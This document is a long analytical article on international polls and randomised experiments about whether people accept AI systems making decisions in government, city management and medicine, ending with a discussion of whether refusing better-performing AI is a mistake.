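Software works most independently where decisions are small, frequent and easy to reverse. None of the software in the table sets priorities, but people build their own into it, for example when they choose whether it counts cars or passengers. Someone who refuses to let AI run a city could consistently accept everything in the table, or accept the traffic lights but object strongly to the cameras.

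The last column gives the formal position, which can differ from what happens in practice. Albania will be able to measure the difference once its new system is working. If officials receive 1,000 recommendations from Diella and depart from 150 of them with written reasons, they are probably making the decisions. If they depart from only two, Diella may be very good, or the officials may have stopped checking. An independent reviewer could find out which by reassessing the bids behind a random sample of accepted recommendations, without seeing Diella's answers.

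## Polls in other countries on giving AI political power

Pollsters outside Russia have asked whether AI should help govern a country, take seats in parliament or manage employees. The best-known of these polls did not include a question about a city that AI runs better than a person, and their wording and samples differ too much to rank any country against the Russian 77%. Still, judging by these polls, such a large refusal doesn't seem unusual.

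### Russians and Americans

In May 2026 VCIOM put a set of American questions to 1,600 Russian adults online. The questions came from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported the answers of 5,023 US adults, whom Pew surveyed from 9 to 15 June 2025. VCIOM published its comparison on 22 June 2026, and TASS and www1.ru reported more of the Russian figures:

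| Opinion | Russia, 2026 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 21% | 10% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 47% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 25% | 50% |
| AI's benefits for society are high | 41% | 25% |
| AI's risks for society are high | 52% | 57% |
| AI should play a big role in searching for financial crimes | 61% | 35% |
| No role for AI in selecting jurors | 38% | 47% |
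| No role in governing the country | 59% | 60% |
| No role in advising people about their faith | 73% | 73% |
| No role in judging whether two people could fall in love | 77% | 66% |

Russians were twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited about AI and half as likely to be mainly worried, yet they rejected it in government about as often. The one-point difference is within the roughly three points that chance alone could produce in random samples of these sizes. The 11-point gap on love is too large to be explained by chance alone, and Russians were stricter there despite being more enthusiastic about AI.

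Both samples appear to be probability samples. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. VCIOM recruits its online panel from people it reaches by dialling random mobile numbers, according to its journal *Monitoring of Public Opinion*. VCIOM describes both groups as internet users, but Pew's sample covers all adults. Russians who stay offline are probably less keen on AI, so the Russian figures may slightly overstate support for it in the country as a whole. Pew's survey is eleven months older, but the share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025 (52%, 51% and 50%), so a big change since then would be surprising.

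The comparison in the financial crime row is less certain than the others. TASS compares the Russian 61% with the 35% of Americans who want AI to play a big role, but another 35% of Americans want it to play a small one. If the Russian figure included both answers, it should be compared with 70%, and Russians would be more reluctant than Americans. TASS is probably right, since VCIOM copied Pew's questions and had every reason to compare the same answers.

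Pew asked Americans what role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Only 4% wanted a big role and 23% a small one, while 13% were unsure or did not answer. The other 60% rejected even a small role, which could be purely advisory. More would presumably have refused if Pew had asked about AI taking over the whole job, because 83% wanted a small role at most. Likewise, Russians who want AI only to suggest options, like most respondents in VCIOM's ethics poll, could accept a small role for it in government and still oppose letting it run a city.

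General optimism about AI varies widely between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. This does not necessarily mean that Southeast Asians want AI to govern them. Russians and Americans also differ in their enthusiasm for AI, but that made little difference to their views on being governed by it.

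### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The 2021 round of European Tech Insights, a survey IE University in Spain has run since 2019, seems to contradict all this. *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to AI algorithms. The survey sampled 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the US and China.

The wording partly explains the answer. Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, paraphrases the proposal as reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to respondents' data and maximise their interests. This combines three proposals. A smaller parliament can be popular on its own. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a cut from 945 members to 600. An algorithm that works for the respondent's own interests is also much more attractive than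 one that has to balance them against everybody else's. And the algorithm would hold only some of the seats, so human members could presumably outvote it.

Support also varied by country. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of respondents in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea. The British figures for and against (31% and 69%) add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to pick a side. If IE University divided its sample evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of six points even with random selection. The British majority against the idea is clear, but the German one could be due to chance. The European majority in the headline could also be due to chance, because it was only 51%.

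The first round, *European Tech Insights 2019* (Rubio and Lastra, 2019), reported that one in four Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about the running of their country. It surveyed 2,500 adults in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The figure had doubled by the 2021 round, but the questions were different, so the increase is not a trend.

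Later rounds don't provide a trend either, since IE University writes new questions each year. Its *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) describes an imaginary app that uses data on people's political opinions to suggest candidates. Across ten countries, 21.2% of respondents would trust it to vote on their behalf. The share varied about as much by age as by country, ranging from 8.8% of people aged 65 and over to 34.8% of those aged 18 to 24, and from 7.0% in the UK to 33.1% in Poland.

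The 2024 round also covered public decisions much closer to the everyday work of a city:

| Decision | AI decides fully automatically | AI with some human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to work | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
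| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

In the traffic row, 77.4% accept AI, and 77.2% do not want it to work without human supervision (54.6 + 22.6). Reporting only one of these figures would badly misrepresent European opinion. Both are close to the Russian 77% by coincidence. Moscow's adaptive signals already run without human supervision, which fewer than a quarter of these Europeans favour, although an operator can step in, and some respondents might well count that as supervision.

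In IE University's 2021 round, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a human civil servant for decisions on their welfare payments or work visas. When the 2024 round offered supervised AI as an option (the middle column), only about a tenth chose full automation. Opinion may have changed in three years, but it seems more likely that many people who chose the algorithm in 2021 would have liked somebody to check it.

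In 2024, 86.5% of Europeans polled wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for the six tasks. 60.9% did not know whether their government already used AI for any public services.

The 2025 round included a question with a premise like Kino Mail and Start's, but none about parliament. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% of 3,010 adults in ten countries would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. The share was at least 84% in every country. Respondents came from online panels that recruit through social media, direct mail and referrals, so the sample was not random, though it was representative by age, sex, region and education.

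A "flawless" AI is a stronger promise than a "better" one, and it rules out the rare disaster that might worry a resident of an AI-run city. Nearly everyone still refused. Some surely didn't believe a machine could be flawless. A boss also differs from a mayor, because people deal with their boss every day and may want sympathy or flexibility. Even so, the result makes the Russian 77% look less extreme.

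### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, runs an international series of surveys called the Global Dialogues. The ninth round included 1,103 people in 69 countries. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project says the sample does not represent any country, so the percentages are best compared with each other.

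In that round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Earlier results were similar. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% for the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, and Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37%. The Collective Intelligence Project's year in review, *Democracy and AI*, reports 58%, but compares AI with *local* elected representatives. The higher figure could come from a different question or a mistake, and the lower one is safer to use because it appears in several places.

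When the project asked how people would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, although 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32.9% of participants (36.6 − 3.7), about nine tenths of those who thought AI could do better, did not choose to let it decide. Some of them might accept AI as a second choice, since the question asked only for the favourite. Even so, this is better evidence than the Russian survey offers that people can consider AI more competent and still not want it in charge.

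The ninth round also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, and then say where it should never decide. For criminal sentences, 70.6% said never, and for the rules everyone lives under, 65.8% did. The second figure is probably the closest foreign counterpart to the 77%. It is 11 points lower, but saying "never" is a stronger position than refusing today, making rules is only part of running a city, and young people who take paid online surveys are probably more open to AI than most.

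At least 45% of every demographic group in the study agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans have to live with them, while the AI is not affected. This resembles the complaint in St Petersburg about unclear responsibility.

### Who or what AI would replace

The human alternative to AI seemed to affect the Russian answers, and it varies just as much between these polls:

| Poll | Alternative to AI | What AI would do | Share in favour of AI |
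|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | None | Play some role in decisions on governing the country | 27% |
| IE University, 2021 | Some members of parliament | Take their seats | 51% |
| IE University, 2021 | A civil servant | Decide on welfare payments or work visas | About 33% |
| IE University, 2025 | A boss who sometimes errs | Be a flawless boss | 10% |
| Kino Mail and Start, 2026 | "A person" | Run a city better | At most 23% |

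The 2021 rows are the most useful because they come from the same survey. Support was about 18 points higher when AI would replace politicians than when it would replace civil servants. Politicians' unpopularity is an obvious explanation, and the survey's organisers favoured it. Diego Rubio, who directed IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, said the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reported. His successor as the survey's spokesman, Oscar Jonsson, blamed a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

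However, the 18 points are only a rough hint of how much the human alternative matters, because the two questions also differed in other ways. One offered a smaller parliament and an algorithm devoted to the respondent's interests, and the other put the respondent's own benefits or visa at stake. To isolate the effect of the alternative, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample the same question, changing only the human named in it, such as "a person" for one half and "your present mayor" for the other.

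Russian results fit the same pattern, and the wording of the question seems to matter more than the country. More than half of Russians favoured replacing deputies with AI in a SuperJob survey published in June 2021, less than three weeks after news of the European 51%, which may have inspired it. Russians therefore gave much the same answer as Europeans when asked about AI replacing politicians, and the same answer as Americans when the question included no alternative.

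Fewer respondents would probably have refused if Kino Mail and Start had named an unpopular mayor instead of "a person", though distrust of a politician doesn't always benefit AI. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* presented the 2019 survey's result as a choice between AI and politicians, yet only a quarter of respondents favoured AI.

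Many people may also dislike having anyone else make decisions for them. In the ninth Global Dialogue, only 8.4% most wanted a human to make community decisions for them, and 3.7% most wanted an AI to. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Kino Mail and Start's question, as Life.ru describes it, did not mention that option. If it had, a human mayor might have done badly against it too.

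## Experiments on whether better results make people accept AI decisions

Experimenters change one part of a question at a time, while pollsters usually ask everyone the same question. Participants typically read about a decision, such as whether to operate on an injured child. Some read that a doctor made it, others that a computer did, and sometimes a third group reads that a doctor decided with a computer's advice. Researchers assign the versions at random, so on average the groups have the same mix of ages, politics and opinions about technology. If acceptance differs between the groups by more than chance would allow, the decision-maker must be the cause.

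To test a condition like the Russian survey's "even if it does better", experimenters must also control the results participants see. They can report that a decision turned out well, give a success rate, or let participants watch a machine perform. People react quite differently to these kinds of evidence.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied it in *Algorithm Aversion* by having people bet on forecasts. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

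Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned how far off they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus covered ten forecasts and paid a dollar for each one that came within five percentiles of the truth.

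In the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model was more accurate than the participants but still missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were much less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among those who had seen neither set of forecasts and 2.6 among those who had seen both. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in both groups, even though their errors were larger.

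The same thing happened when the human forecaster was a stranger, so pride in one's own judgement is not the whole explanation. It also happened in two studies where the model had a much bigger advantage. These asked which US states had the most airline passengers, and people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human.

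The effect was weaker in the larger airline study, though. The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no facts go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The published test statistics imply a phi between seeing both sets of forecasts and betting against the model of 0.38 in the first study and 0.15 in the airline study. The tasks, payments and participants also differed, so the model's bigger advantage in the airline study may be only part of the reason. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that a large enough advantage would overcome the aversion.

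Participants who had seen no forecasts trusted the model more than themselves, so the aversion came from experience. Half of the Russian respondents use AI regularly and have probably seen it make mistakes, which might help explain their refusals. But in VCIOM's poll on money, experienced users were more willing than others to turn to AI for major decisions, perhaps because people who find a chatbot useless stop using it, a kind of self-selection that random assignment prevents.

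### When people prefer the algorithm

By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants made an estimate from a picture, forecast the popularity of songs, and predicted romantic attraction.

Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by how far people move towards it. Suppose someone guesses that a suitcase weighs 20 kilograms, hears that it weighs 30, and settles on 24. They moved four of the ten kilograms towards the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.4. If two groups receive identical advice but are told it came from different sources, any difference beyond chance in the average weight they give it must come from the stated source.

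Logg and colleagues report that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Participants who take advice still choose the final number, while Dietvorst's participants had to hand over all ten forecasts or none. This difference resembles the one between advisory use and delegation, and probably explains some of the conflict between the two papers. It cannot explain why only the groups in Dietvorst's studies that had seen the model's mistakes turned away from it, because every group faced the same all-or-nothing choice.

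### Decisions about life and death

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), studied decisions in which people can die or lose their freedom. Their participants were Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Most of the studies had between 200 and 500 participants.

In the medical story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or HealthComp, a computer system, decides to operate. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. Other studies asked the same about parole and a missile strike:

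| Decision | Result | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole for prisoners | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 |
| Operation on the child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation on the child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

A computer whose decision cured the child scored slightly lower than a doctor whose decision killed him. This comparison is rough because the scores come from separate studies, and the story in which the child died also described the doctor as compassionate and the computer as lacking compassion. The comparison between doctor and computer within each study is clean. Cohen's *d*, the gap between their average scores divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.79 when the child died and 0.62 when he recovered. A good result therefore reduced the gap only a little, if at all.

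Another study, of 459 people, varied both the decision-maker and the result of the missile strike. Acceptance was 1.6 points lower when a computer made the decision instead of a human officer, and 0.7 points lower when the strike killed four schoolchildren instead of a terrorist.

But the doctor and the computer made the same decision with the same outcome, so even a good result gave participants no reason to expect the computer to do better than the doctor next time. Bigman and Gray's last study is much closer to the Russian survey's condition because it gave participants the decision-makers' success rates.

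In one version, 201 people chose who should decide about the operation. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, the share rose to 72%.

In the other version, each of 409 people read about only one decision-maker and rated how acceptable it was. They also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Here the better record made no detectable difference to the ratings. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, compared with 2.94 for the doctor with a 75% rate.

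Bigman and Gray conclude that people accept an expert machine only when its advantage is very obvious, as it is in a direct comparison. However, the two versions also asked different questions. Someone who thinks that nobody should decide without the parents could still pick the computer when forced to choose. The ordinary doctor scored just below the middle of the scale, which suggests that some participants felt this way.

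The Russian question, as Life.ru describes it, compared AI directly with a person, as the first version did. But 77% refused, while 72% in the experiment chose the machine. Respondents may have found the word "better" less convincing than two success rates, or they may think running a city is very different from deciding on one operation. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since an operation has an agreed aim and ends the same day.

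Bigman and Gray also gave 100 people the option of a doctor who hears the computer's recommendation and then decides. Sixty-four chose this, 32 preferred the doctor alone, and 4 preferred the computer alone. The results are very similar to those of the Russian polls in which most people wanted AI to advise and hardly anyone wanted it to decide.

### Budgets, wind farms and public services

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested a decision much more like the ones a city makes. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about the annual budget of the European Union. One group read that politicians decided the budget, another that an AI system decided it alone, and the third that AI made proposals and politicians passed them. All three groups saw the same pie chart of how the money would be divided.

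The researchers measured legitimacy with several questions on five-point scales. This table gives the change compared with politicians deciding on their own:

| What participants judged | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Whether the budget would reach its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
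| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

In the last column, only the loss of influence is too large to attribute to chance. Giving politicians the final say removed nearly all the other objections. People also agreed less with the budget when AI had made it, even though the pie chart was the same.

Participants read that AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but they still thought it less likely than politicians to reach the budget's goals. Promising better results did not make people believe in them, and the Russian survey's condition was also only a promise.

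The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) says the experiment showed that people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. "Less legitimate" would be more accurate, since AI alone scored 3.15 for reaching the goals, slightly above the middle of the scale, while politicians scored only 1.90 for citizens' influence.

In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used similar measures to study the choice of sites for wind turbines, a decision that affects particular towns. They ran their experiment in summer 2022 with 1,205 Germans, whose mix of age, gender and education matched the population's. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a council of citizens did. The regional authority had to approve the proposals in both versions.

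The citizens' council scored slightly higher for people's influence on the decision. There was no detectable difference in the fairness of the process, its results or agreement with the decision. This is a good result for AI, since a citizens' council exists to let people take part. But the AI also used data on whether residents would accept the turbines, and officials made the final decision. As Lünich and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment compared two complete procedures, so it does not isolate the effect of AI.

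*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment on trust in government, based on answers from 1,198 people recruited to resemble the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions of government work, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described AI doing it with clear advantages. The rest described the advantages but also warned that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

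With the benefits alone, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the feeling of losing control over government also rose, by 0.36 points. So people who accepted that AI improved a service could still feel that they had lost control over government.

The warnings had a much bigger effect. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level with officials, even though these participants had also read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the state to use less AI. However, Wuttke and colleagues did not include similar warnings about officials, such as long delays or arbitrary decisions. The experiment shows that people react strongly to AI's risks, but not that they would prefer officials after hearing about the faults of both.

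There is less evidence about local government. In *Legit or Not*, a student thesis from Leiden University, Sanchez Velez (2025) varied task complexity and human involvement in an experiment with 164 participants. Each side of a comparison had about 82 people, so the experiment could easily miss effects as small as those of the benefits in the British experiment.

### What might explain the refusals

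Some people refuse AI decisions because they doubt that AI does better. The share who chose HealthComp rose from 7% to 72% once its record was clearly superior, so most people who had rejected it at equal performance would presumably have changed their minds. In Dietvorst's studies, lower confidence in the model also helped explain why people bet against it.

Doubt cannot explain everything, since 28% still chose a doctor who failed five times as often. In Dietvorst's larger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Those who had seen it perform also thought it more likely to make a really bad forecast. They may have been weighing its better usual performance against the risk of a rare disaster.

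St Petersburg residents who were wary of AI most often said they distrusted it because nobody could be held responsible. The EU budget experiment gives this some indirect support, because ratings of the process recovered when politicians approved AI's proposals, as does the British warning that people could not properly challenge AI's decisions. Yet Dietvorst's participants rejected the model when only their own bonus was at stake and nobody needed to answer to them. Responsibility may matter a lot in government, but people can be averse to algorithms even when they aren't thinking about responsibility.

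People may object to an AI running a city because they can vote out a mayor but might be unable to remove the AI once the city has dismissed its experienced officials. The British warning about dependence supports this explanation, since it made people feel strongly that they had lost control. However, the warnings about opaque and unchallengeable decisions had almost the same effect, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. Many people also rejected HealthComp's decision, even though it concerned only one patient.

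Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, again let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. More people used the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to adjust a forecast slightly is much less power than being able to remove a decision-maker, but a right to correct an AI system might persuade some of those who would refuse to give it full control.

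Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people want moral decisions to come from a mind that can think and feel. Participants rated HealthComp's ability to feel at 1.26 out of 5 and the doctor's at 4.03. Another study, which involved no machines, supports this explanation. People found it less acceptable for a human officer to decide on a missile strike when he was described as having little capacity for thought or for emotion.

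The tests with machines were less clear. Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, but acceptance was 2.43, barely above the 2.29 for an emotionless version. The test was weak because participants still thought the expressive version felt very little. In the story where the child recovered, the perceived ability to think helped explain the gap, but the perceived ability to feel did not. Logg's finding about romantic attraction is a bigger problem for this explanation, because attraction seems to need human understanding more than most subjects do.

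Loss of self-government is the explanation closest to the city question. When AI decided the EU budget alone, citizens' influence fell the most, and it was the only measure on which politicians' approval did not make up for the loss. Influence was also the only measure on which the citizens' council did better than AI. König, who studied how people's ideas of democracy relate to their support for AI in politics, found that populists appear to oppose AI in political decisions. Populists usually distrust politicians, so their opposition suggests that they want the people to hold power, not a machine.

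Self-government cannot be the source of aversion in general, because it plays no part in a bet on airline passengers or an operation on a stranger's child. The score of 1.90 for politicians also shows that people feel they have little influence to lose. But the score was even lower for AI, and people may value the little influence they have.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

The case against refusing AI decisions starts with evidence that algorithms predict more accurately than people. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. In the first study Dietvorst and colleagues ran themselves, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Those who bet on their own forecasts wanted the money but chose the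 worse way to get it, so they made a mistake by their own standards.

Rejecting the option with better results can also harm other people. In 1,000 operations like the one in Bigman and Gray's last study, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% would mean 200 more successful operations. If the doctor decided in 28% of the 1,000 cases, as participants preferred, 56 of those additional successes would not happen. Businesses seem to make similar choices. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors.

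City residents could lose in the same way if they rejected an algorithm after one notorious error, even though it sent ambulances to the right place more often than dispatchers did. Their choice would lead to more deaths, probably without their realising it. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to forgive an admissions committee sooner than an algorithm for the same mistake, and voters may likewise forgive a mayor sooner.

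The reply is that a forecaster only has to be right, while residents may also want to choose who governs them, argue with that person and vote for somebody else. If a neighbouring city had a much better mayor, many people would still object to that mayor taking over their own city without an election, even if they knew the mayor was more competent, because they also want self-government. A better-run city without it could be worse for them overall.

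Acceptance also depends on more than getting a good result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a visual display shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display raised the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their own preferences. The AI helped people understand one another but did not make the decisions.

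Someone who accepts this reply still has to decide how much self-government is worth. It is a weak reason to refuse an AI dispatcher that saves lives, because residents would lose little control over what the ambulance service is for. The case for refusing is much stronger when AI would choose between a hospital wing and a tram line. People can reasonably disagree about the cases in between, and those who would suffer most from a worse service deserve particular weight.

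Even people who do not value self-government for its own sake have a practical reason for caution. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early benefits encourage a government to rely on AI until officials lose the skills to replace it. An AI that does better this year could do worse after its suppliers change it or the city's needs change. It might be sensible to let AI do more while paying to keep people who can take the work back, but this would use up some of the savings that made AI attractive.
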